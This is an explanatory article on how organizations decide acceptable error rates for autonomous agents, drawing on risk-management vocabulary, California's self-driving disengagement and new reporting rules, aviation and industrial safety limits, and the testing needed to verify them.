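# How organizations disagree about acceptable error rates for autonomous agents

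## What it means to accept an error rate

An autonomous agent is a system that takes actions, such as driving a car, diagnosing a patient or changing software, without a person approving each one. Every agent fails some of the time, so the organizations that build, approve or use agents have to decide how often failure is acceptable. An organization that keeps an agent in service is accepting its failure rate, even if nobody there has discussed it. Accepted rates vary widely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. A company whose AI agent processes invoices may accept errors in one invoice out of 100.

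An error rate is the number of defined failures divided by a stated unit of exposure, such as miles, patients, tasks or hours. Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. A payment to the wrong supplier surely does, but a payment one day late may or may not. Rates with different exposure units are not directly comparable. To convert a rate per invoice into a rate per hour, one needs to know how many invoices the agent handles in an hour. Even then, the failures would differ in severity, meaning how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can undo it. For example, an organization can usually recover a duplicate payment to a regular supplier but usually can't recover money sent to a fraudster.

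NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. An error rate covers only the probability, so it is not enough to judge the risk. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes 100 errors daily. PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026) uses the same arithmetic in its headline. Those errors are trivial if the typical one is a mistyped reference number that the supplier's clerk easily corrects, but if each one sends an unrecoverable $5,000 to a stranger's account, the company loses $500,000 a day.

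An agent's error rate can be measured before or after precautions. Suppose a clerk checks every invoice and catches nine errors in ten. The agent still errs 1% of the time, but only ten bad invoices a day get through. Those ten are the residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. Risk managers call the risk before precautions the inherent risk. Anyone who quotes an agent's error rate should say whether they measured it before or after the checks, since the two rates here differ by a factor of ten. An acceptance criterion is the test that a system must pass for its residual risk to count as acceptable. It can be a number, such as ten misdirected payments a day, a comparison with the people who used to do the work, or an instruction to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

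### Appetite and tolerance

Companies had a language for accepting risk well before they had AI agents. Much of it comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body backed by five US accounting, auditing and finance associations. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) defines risk appetite as the broad amount of risk an entity is willing to accept in pursuit of its mission, and risk tolerance as the acceptable variation around a particular objective. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its own vocabulary, Guide 73, in 2009. CMSWire's *Do You Know the Difference Between Risk Tolerance and Risk Appetite* reproduces its definition of appetite, the "amount and type of risk" that an organization is willing to pursue or retain. Fraunhofer's *Risk Tolerance* quotes its definition of tolerance, the "readiness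 to bear the risk after risk treatment" (that is, after precautions).

*Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), a paper commissioned by COSO, illustrates the difference between risk appetite and risk tolerance with a manufacturer of engineered wood in a highly competitive market. The company's appetite is to accept more product defects in return for cheaper raw materials. Its tolerance is a target of one flaw per 1,000 board feet, which production staff may exceed, up to 1.5 flaws, if the cheaper materials save at least 10%. A supervisor can use the tolerance, but not the appetite, to decide whether a particular batch may leave the plant, because only the tolerance has an exposure unit, a limit and a condition. For example, a batch with 1.4 flaws per 1,000 board feet may leave if the materials saved 12%, but not if they saved 5%.

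A risk appetite can also be a number. Rittenberg and Martens describe a financial company that wants losses on bad loans to stay within 0.25% of its portfolio. Its tolerance is the small margin above that figure, and management expects serious corrective action once losses pass 0.28%. This is tolerance in COSO's sense, a band around a target. The 2004 framework gives the example of a company that aims to deliver 98% of orders on time and accepts anything from 97% to 100%. ISO defines tolerance without a target, as readiness to bear the risk that remains after precautions. For an agent's error rate, the two definitions are much the same in practice, because nobody minds if the agent makes fewer errors than planned. Risk tolerance in both senses can be defined as the most risk an organization will bear in a particular activity once its precautions are in place.

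In practice, organizations use these terms more loosely. Among the national definitions of tolerance that Fraunhofer collects, Canada's concerns the willingness to accept or reject a given level of residual risk, and Saudi Arabia's is close to COSO's. The American definition is the level of risk an entity will assume to achieve a desired result, which is very hard to distinguish from appetite. A NIST glossary lists it alongside ISO's definition. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000, ISO's main risk management standard, defined neither term (Wolters Kluwer, 2021). Two companies that both say they have a "low risk tolerance" for their agents may therefore mean different things.

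None of these definitions requires an organization to minimize its risk. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Guidelines on Risk Appetite Statements* (2019), written for United Nations agencies, warn that pursuing zero risk is prohibitively costly and that an organization can take too little risk as well as too much. NIST doesn't prescribe a level of risk tolerance for AI and lets organizations choose their own, within applicable law and sector rules. COSO has since applied its approach to AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), which offers minimum controls and starter metrics for eight types of use. According to the accounting firm EisnerAmper, these include invoice matching and agents that carry out multi-step tasks with minimal human input.

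### What organizations write down and what they live with

A stated tolerance is a limit in a law, standard, contract or policy. A revealed tolerance is the error rate an organization accepts in practice. An observer can infer it from what the organization deploys, checks and withdraws. The idea resembles revealed preference in economics, where purchases are better evidence of what people want than survey answers.

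An example in COSO's 2004 framework shows how stated and revealed tolerance can differ, though the framework does not use these terms. A district sales manager who is authorized to sell at 35% off the list price decides to offer a temporary 45% discount to gain market share. Management can overrule the decision, but if it knows about the discount and lets it stand, the stated limit is still 35% while the limit in practice is 45%. The same thing can happen with an agent. If the policy allows 0.5% wrong payments, the monthly reports show 2%, and nobody restricts the agent, the revealed tolerance is at least 2%.

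Some organizations convey their risk appetite through conduct alone. Rittenberg and Martens describe an aerospace supplier whose managers were comfortable conveying it through their actions and performance reviews. As the company grew, newer units did not get the message, and one division incurred losses after ignoring a policy whose purpose it had not understood.

Behaviour is imperfect evidence, however, because an organization can put up with a risk it has not noticed. Another company in the same paper ignored many health and safety regulations and paid the fines, which came to much less than compliance would have cost. The company had not grasped that the government could shut it down, so an observer who inferred a high tolerance for regulatory trouble could not have known whether it would have accepted that risk. Similarly, a firm that never measures its agent's errors has a revealed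 tolerance for them but has not decided to accept them.

### When checking is worth its cost

Sensible organizations accept such different error rates partly because preventing a loss sometimes costs more than the loss itself. COSO describes a government agency that considered insuring its buildings against fire, found that the insurance would cost more than the likely cost of replacement, and decided to bear the risk. Human review of an agent's work raises the same question of whether the protection would cost more than the likely losses.

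Let *p* be the agent's error rate per task and *L* the loss from each error. Without review, the expected loss per task is *pL*. Now suppose that a person reviews every task at a cost of *c* and catches a fraction *d* of the errors in time to prevent the loss. The organization pays *c* on every task and still suffers the errors that slip through, so its expected cost per task is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review pays when this is less than *pL*. Subtracting the errors that get through from both sides leaves *c* < *pdL*, or

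*p* > *c* / (*dL*).

Below the break-even rate, a firm that considers only its own costs should accept the errors rather than pay for review. If a review costs $1 and catches 90% of errors, the break-even rate is 1/45, or about 2.2%, when an error costs $50, and 1/4,500, or about 0.022%, when an error costs $5,000. The figures for the agent that handles 10,000 invoices a day with a 1% error rate are as follows.

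| Loss per error | Daily cost without review | Daily cost with review | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5,000 | $10,500 | about 2.2% |
| $5,000 | $500,000 | $60,000 | about 0.022% |

The first firm would waste $5,500 a day if it checked, while the second would waste $440,000 a day if it didn't. They reason the same way, pay their reviewers the same and use the same agent, but the error rates at which they start checking differ by a factor of a hundred. So a gap between two organizations' accepted error rates is weak evidence that one is more careful than the other.

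Solving the same inequality for the loss instead of the rate shows which invoices are worth reviewing. At a 1% error rate, review pays on any invoice where a mistake would cost more than about $111. This assumes that the agent is equally error-prone on large and small invoices, which a firm would want to verify.

Whether to use the agent at all is a separate question. In the $5,000 case, errors and review together still cost $6 per invoice, so the agent is worth using only if it saves more than that compared with the alternative, counting the cost of the alternative's own errors.

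Some of the inputs are also hard to estimate. COSO observes that organizations can usually quantify the cost of a precaution fairly precisely, but often have to value its benefit more subjectively. Here *c* is a wage bill, but *d* and *L* are often guesses. If reviewers catch half of the errors instead of 90%, the first firm's break-even rate rises from 2.2% to 4%. *d* may well fall as the agent improves, because a reviewer who sees one bad invoice in several thousand has little reason to stay alert.

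### What the rule leaves out

The *L* in the rule is a loss to whoever pays for the review. A small supplier whose payment goes astray for two months may miss its own payroll, but the calculation leaves out that harm unless a contract, a court or a regulator makes the firm pay for it. NIST notes that residual risk falls directly on end users and affected communities. The corporate vocabulary makes this easy to overlook. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), a later version of its vocabulary, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice tend to be the organization's own. Safety standards, by contrast, define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi and colleagues explain.

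Irreversible harm poses a different problem because the rule uses averages. Imagine an agent that errs on 0.02% of its 10,000 daily invoices, or twice a day. Nearly all of its errors cost nothing, but one in a thousand costs $5 million, so the average loss is $5,000 per error. The error rate is just under the break-even point, and review would cost $10,000 a day to prevent $9,000 of the $10,000 in expected daily losses. Under the rule, the firm should skip review, even though it should expect a $5 million loss about once every 500 days. A large bank could absorb that loss, but a company with $3 million in reserves would go under, and later savings on review could not reverse that. The UN guidelines use the term "risk capacity" for the amount of risk an organization can support, as distinct from the amount it is willing to take. Deaths are even harder to account for because there is no agreed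 value for *L*. Ziosi and colleagues judge cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify, and industries such as aviation instead cap the probability of catastrophic failure.

The rule also assumes that *p* is known, but in practice somebody has to estimate it. Suppose a firm checks 500 of the agent's invoices and finds no errors. If the true rate were 2.2%, a clean sample of that size would be nearly impossible, so the firm with $50 errors can stop checking with some confidence. But an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would produce a clean sample about 61% of the time, and 0.1% is more than four times the break-even rate for the firm with $5,000 errors, so that firm can't tell from the same result whether to stop checking. NIST adds that measurements from a laboratory or other controlled setting may differ from the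 risks that emerge in operation.

Errors may also cluster. John Landy, the Billtrust executive who wrote the PYMNTS piece, warns that badly governed data leads agents to make flawed decisions at scale, and a single corrupted supplier file could affect a whole day's payments. At 10,000 invoices a day, an average error rate of 1% over 100 days can mean 100 scattered errors every day, or 99 perfect days and one on which every invoice is wrong. A clerk who checks five invoices each morning would catch the bad day at once but miss nearly all of the scattered errors.

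## What counts as an error: disengagements of self-driving cars

A disengagement occurs when a self-driving test vehicle or its safety driver turns off autonomous mode. From 2014 until 2026, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements and miles driven every year. Miles per disengagement looks like the inverse of an error rate, and newspapers and campaigners used it to compare companies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the reports in April 2026 because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they had not provided meaningful insight into safety.

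### Who reported, and what they counted

The reporting duty applied to companies with a permit to test, with or without a safety driver (a person at the wheel who can take control at any moment). California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which announced the last annual figures, says the duty didn't cover testing on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or any system below Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering society. A Level 2 system steers and brakes but needs constant human supervision, while a system at Level 3 or above does all the driving when it is on. According to The Robot Report, Tesla said that in 2018 it had operated no autonomous vehicles as California law defines them. Times when its customers took back control from its driver-assistance software therefore didn't count.

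Companies also did not have to report disengagements in commercial service, because the deployment permit a company needs to charge passengers carried no such requirement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together reported fewer than half as many test miles over roughly the same period, so most of the largest fleet's driving was left out of the disengagement figures.

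The definition of a disengagement was also unsettled. In the California State Assembly paper, it is a deactivation that happens because the technology has failed or because safety requires someone to take over immediately. The California DMV describes the same reporting requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If a driver takes over to pull into a gas station, that is a disengagement under the DMV's description but not under the Assembly paper's. If two branches of the state government read the rule differently, companies probably did too. The Robot Report observed that each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement.

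In the last reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles, of which 4.2 million were driverless. The year before, 552,895 of 4.5 million miles were driverless, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The state's count of take-overs therefore increasingly covered cars with no driver who could take over. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published disengagement rates for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

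| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

On these figures, Zoox's cars drove three times as far per disengagement as Waymo's and 94 times as far as Nuro's. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its average runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles, well above Waymo's 17,000 to 22,000. The difference could come from the companies' instructions to drivers or their routes as easily as from their software. The California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Consumer Watchdog compared them anyway and called Uber's plan to deploy Nuro's technology "frightening". The group was criticizing a ballot measure by Uber, Nuro's partner,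 to limit liability.

### One car, two rates

Suppose two companies run identical cars with identical software over the same 100,000 miles of streets. Each car gets into 200 situations that would make a watchful person uneasy. If no one intervened, the software would handle 190 of them safely, and the car would hit something in the other ten.

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, each test the same car for 100,000 miles. A tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they have a doubt. They take over 200 times and hit nothing, and A reports one disengagement every 500 miles. B tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks certain. They take over nine times, but on a tenth occasion they wait too long and the car hits a parked van. B reports one disengagement every 11,111 miles, which makes its car look 22 times better than A's even though its testing was more dangerous.

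If A replays its take-overs in a simulator and reports only the ten that would have ended in a collision, its figure rises to 10,000 miles. This example draws on real practices. According to Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports*, companies typically told safety drivers to disengage if they had any doubts, and what counted as a doubt varied by driver and by company. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, tested its disengagements in a simulator.

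The route matters as well, since urban streets with pedestrians are much harder than highways. A car that disengages every 1,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 miles on the highway would average about 1,900 miles per disengagement if it split its miles evenly between the two, and about 6,900 if 90% of its miles were on the highway. Its owner could therefore more than triple the published figure by shifting miles to the highway, with no change to the software.

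### Was the metric worth having?

The headline figure counts disengagements without regard to severity. In October 2021, the driving system of a Pony.ai test car shut itself down after a series of errors in rounding small numbers, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. That event counts the same as a driver taking over because a cyclist looks unsteady.

A worse problem is that a company can improve its figure by asking its safety drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which is faster and cheaper than improving its software. During testing, the safety driver is the main precaution, so most disengagements are errors or suspected errors that the driver caught. The count is therefore closer to a measure of risk before precautions than of residual risk. An accounts department that penalized its clerks for every bad invoice they stopped would soon find them stopping fewer.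 The published counts don't show whether any company pressed its drivers to wait.

Still, the reports were useful because anybody could read them. Claims Journal (2020) called them a selective snapshot but also the only standardized measure of the technology open to the US public. They were most useful for following one company over time, because a company's routes and instructions probably differ less from year to year than from a rival's. The Robot Report's figures show that miles per disengagement rose between 2017 and 2018 from 5,596 to 11,017 at Waymo, from 1,254 to 5,205 at GM's Cruise, and from 283 to 1,923 at Zoox. Zoox's figure for 2025 is about 32 times its figure for 2018. Some of that increase could come from safety drivers being less quick to take over, since the take-over rule alone changed the figure by a factor of 22 in the invented example, but it would be odd if none of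 it came from better software.

Other trends are harder to interpret. Apple rose from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a single year while sharply cutting its test mileage. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) had already called Apple's earlier number ridiculous and disengagements a "messy" statistic. Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which might mean that its software got worse or that it moved to harder streets or a new vehicle. The drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason to ask Nuro what happened.

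California never set a maximum disengagement rate, and it seems to have tolerated almost any rate as long as a safety driver was there to catch the errors. Apple tested on public roads at roughly one disengagement per mile. The California State Assembly paper counts only two manufacturers that the DMV acted against, both after a collision. Pony.ai lost its permit after hitting the sign. Cruise lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023 and the company faced claims that it had misrepresented the crash to the DMV.

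### What replaced the reports

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on April 28, 2026. Under the final text for test vehicles, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies must file monthly reports of system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles driven instead of disengagement reports. This requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the effective date as April 28, so the requirement would start on August 26, 2026. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so neither set of reports covers the almost nine months of testing in between.

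| Requirement | Applies to | Starts | Tolerable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-failure reports | Tests with a safety driver | August 26, 2026 | None |
| Immobilization reports | Driverless tests | August 26, 2026 | None |
| Hard-braking reports | All tests | August 26, 2026 | None |
| Police notices | All autonomous vehicles | July 1, 2026 | Zero in principle, but no set penalty |
| Safety case | Permit applicants | April 28, 2026 | No "unreasonable risk" |
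| Test mileage | Permit applicants | April 28, 2026 | A minimum of miles, no maximum of failures |

Companies with deployment permits must also report system failures, immobilizations and mileage, which closes the largest gap in the old scheme. Companies with either kind of permit must now file crash reports, which are used to compare self-driving cars with human drivers.

*System failures* are the nearest successor to disengagements. A company must report a take-over only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Manufacturers had collectively opposed expanding disengagement reporting, and the DMV agreed with them that routine take-overs were clutter. In the invented example, A's 190 unnecessary take-overs would drop out of the count, and the two companies' figures would be much closer. A also couldn't use a simulator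 to exclude system failures, because companies must report every one whatever a simulation predicts.

The company still has to judge whether the driver was reacting to a malfunction. Suppose four of the ten dangerous situations came from a faulty sensor and six from software that was working as designed but misjudged a gap. The definition includes "degraded" performance, which may or may not cover a bad decision by working software, so the same car could have either four reportable failures or ten.

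An *immobilization* is a stop in a live traffic lane after which a driverless car cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The DMV used to learn of these stops from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long the car was stuck and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle, which gives some indication of severity. The definition still excludes a car that eventually drives off by itself, even if it disrupted traffic. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Many of those stops might not count as immobilizations.

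*Hard braking* requires no human judgment to identify. An event counts if the car brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, so sudden stops are worth monitoring. The rule sets no limit on the number of events, so a company whose cars brake this hard a thousand times a month complies if it reports them all. An event is also not necessarily an error, since a car should brake hard for a child. Companies must therefore report what the system identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object".

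*Notices of noncompliance* come from police officers who see an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic law, so their number will depend partly on how many officers are watching. The California State Assembly paper gives their start date as January 1, 2026, but the adopted regulation gives July 1. The company must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Traffic law implies that the tolerable number of violations is zero, but the notices carry no specified penalty, and according to the Assembly paper, it was unclear what the DMV would do with them.

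### Getting a permit

The permit requirements come closer to defining acceptable risk. Applicants must describe their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. It must cover 14 elements, including cybersecurity and incident analysis. The DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard covers these systems, so it asks companies to explain which standards and methods they used. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk" and leave the DMV wide discretion.

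The phrase is new in the approval test for commercial service. The marked-up text of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* shows that the DMV previously had to be satisfied that the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording at least makes clear that some risk is acceptable, though it doesn't specify how much.

An ordinary car needs 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 without one before driverless commercial service. Heavy trucks need 500,000 at each stage, of which up to 400,000 may be outside California, and vehicles that go no faster than 25 mph need 10,000. These requirements set a minimum test distance but don't limit the number of errors. A car would meet the 50,000-mile requirement with about 77 disengagements at Nuro's 2025 rate, or with fewer than one at Zoox's. Based on its reported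 test mileage in 2025, Waymo covered 50,000 miles every five or six days on average.

The DMV will see an applicant's record of failures and can refuse a permit because of it. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit already in force, and it rarely did; when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency responders in August 2023, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now also order a smaller fleet, shorter hours, a smaller area or the return of a safety driver. Each order will be evidence of how many stranded cars or system failures the DMV is unwilling to accept.

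## Numerical limits on dangerous failures, and the testing needed to prove them

California sets a minimum number of test miles for self-driving cars but no maximum number of failures. Regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors instead set a maximum probability for a failure based on how it could harm people, with lower limits for worse harm. For the worst failures, the limits are too low to verify by testing, so these regulators also look at how engineers developed the equipment.

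### Aviation's severity scale

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, classifies failures by their effect on the airplane and the people in it. It sets limits for four of the five classes, all except failures with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment system.

| Severity | Typical effect on passengers | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
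|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

The limit falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity. The break-even error rate for invoices also fell when errors cost more, but this limit does not depend on assigning a monetary value to a death.

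The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that roughly 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that a new airplane's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once per 10 million hours. Checking the total across every hazard was laborious, so they assumed that an airplane has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which came to one in a billion per flight hour.

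The limit therefore applies to one failure condition, such as losing all control of the airplane's pitch, not to the whole airplane. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours. A single condition at the limit would occur an average of 0.06 times in the life of the fleet, which fits the FAA's aim that no such condition should ever occur in service. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about six catastrophes. The FAA says the figures are not goals for accident rates, and it has kept them because safety in service has been acceptable.

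Meeting the numerical limit isn't enough for approval. With narrow exceptions, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

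### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, grades protective functions by how reliably they work. One such function is closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), engineers count failures per demand if the function has to act no more than once a year, and per hour if it has to act more often or continuously. Intertek (2026), a certification company, reproduces the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs).

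| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). A function that the plant needs once a year therefore gets about the same level on either scale.

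Engineers choose a level by working back from the accident rate they will tolerate. Suppose the pressure in a tank gets too high once every ten years, and the tank explodes if the valve then fails to close. If the company tolerates one explosion in 20,000 years, the valve may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which requires SIL 3. If better controls cut the dangerous pressure rises to one a century, the valve may fail on one demand in 200, and SIL 2 is enough. The level depends on how often the plant relies on the valve as well as on how bad an explosion would be. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* expresses the same idea as a risk-reduction factor, which runs from 1,000 to 10,000 for SIL 3.

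HSE treats one dangerous failure per billion hours as the lowest rate that anyone can credibly claim under the industrial standard for a protective system in continuous use. Aviation uses the same rate as its maximum for a catastrophic failure condition, although a failure condition on an airplane usually results from several failures combined.

The two fields also make different assumptions about human error. HSE assumes that operators will typically fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, and one time in 100 at best. The clerk who caught nine bad invoices in ten would be a typical operator by this standard. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors, and it lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warning is recognizable and the workload isn't excessive. Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346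 people, after software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Congress later told the FAA to emphasize documenting pilot response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

### Four principles for choosing a limit

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four principles from which a company can derive an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. A hypothetical town that plans to run 100 driverless minibuses can illustrate how much the choice of principle matters. The minibuses would cover 5 million miles a year, and 20,000 people would share the risk equally. Engineers predict an average of one death every ten years, or two per 100 million miles. Over the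 same distance, human drivers would cause three deaths on the same streets, and an older automated shuttle on a fenced track causes one.

| Principle | Most deaths per year the fleet may cause | Verdict on 0.1 deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | 2, and fewer wherever reasonably practicable | Allowed if the town has taken every reasonably practicable precaution |
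| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB) | 0.05 | Rejected |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | 0.2 | Allowed |
| Positive risk balance | Just under 0.15 | Allowed |

The loosest limit is 40 times the strictest, for the same minibuses.

British health and safety law is based on keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets the limit of tolerable risk at a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It classes risks below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. Each person exposed to the minibuses has a one-in-200,000 chance of death per year, which falls in this middle range.

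HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains the test for what is reasonably practicable, which comes from a 1949 court case. The operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose better sensors would halve deaths, and the town values each prevented death at £2 million. The sensors would be worth £100,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject them at £150,000 a year, but under ALARP the town would probably have to buy them. At £5 million a year it could probably refuse. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, though it allows a greater disproportion when the initial risk is larger.

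Inspectors rarely decide a case on the upper limits. In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was one in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. Inspectors usually judge a company against established good practice, but a new technology may not have any. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

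*GAMAB* stands for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes it as requiring a new system to exceed the safety and performance of existing or previous ones. The result depends on which existing system the town chooses for comparison. The new minibuses fail against the shuttle, but the shuttle runs on a fenced track and never meets a cyclist. They pass if the town compares them with human-driven minibuses instead.

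*MEM* starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, which is that of older children. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at two in 10,000 per year. It allows a new technology to add at most a twentieth of that, or one in 100,000, because it assumes a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems. The minibuses add half the permitted risk, so they pass. But if the same 0.1 deaths a year occurred among only 5,000 people, each would face a risk of one in 50,000, and the minibuses would fail MEM while still meeting HSE's limits. Child mortality has also fallen in many countries, so a town that used a current figure might get a stricter limit.

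*Positive risk balance* requires fewer deaths and injuries than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver would cause. Because it compares totals, it can hide a shift in who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers would kill 0.12 passengers and 0.03 pedestrians a year, and the driverless minibuses would kill 0.04 passengers and 0.06 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by a third, but pedestrian deaths double. Pedestrians might reasonably object, since they don't benefit from the ride. The result also depends on whether the town compares the minibuses with average human drivers or with careful and competent ones.

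ALARP's upper limit and MEM restrict the risk to each person, while GAMAB and positive risk balance, as applied here, restrict the risk per mile. If the town doubled the mileage without adding passengers, each person's risk would double but the risk per mile would stay the same. An organization that quickly expands an agent's use may therefore exceed a per-person limit while still meeting a per-mile one.

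### How much testing a limit requires

Let *p* be the highest failure probability per unit of exposure that the criterion allows, and let *n* be the number of units tested. If the true probability is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p* needs that chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

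Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small,

*n* ≥ 3/*p*, approximately.

Here "95% confidence" means that a system whose dangerous failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how reliable such systems tend to be.

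| Limit | Failure-free exposure needed |
|---|---|
| 1 wrong invoice in 4,500 | about 13,500 invoices |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | about 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic failure in 1 billion flight hours | about 3 billion flight hours |

The first row shows the break-even rate for the firm whose errors cost $5,000 each. Its agent handles 13,500 invoices in a day and a half, and the firm could check them all for $13,500 at $1 per review. Proving the rate in the last row would require 1,000 airplanes to fly day and night for more than 340 years.

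The calculation in the third row made this problem well known in the car industry. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. At an average of 25 mph, 100 cars driving around the clock would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Fleets have since grown, but Waymo collected its California miles largely by carrying passengers, after regulators had already accepted the risk. California requires 50,000 driverless test miles, which is far too few to measure the death rate. Completing them without a failure of any kind would only show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once every 16,700 miles or so.

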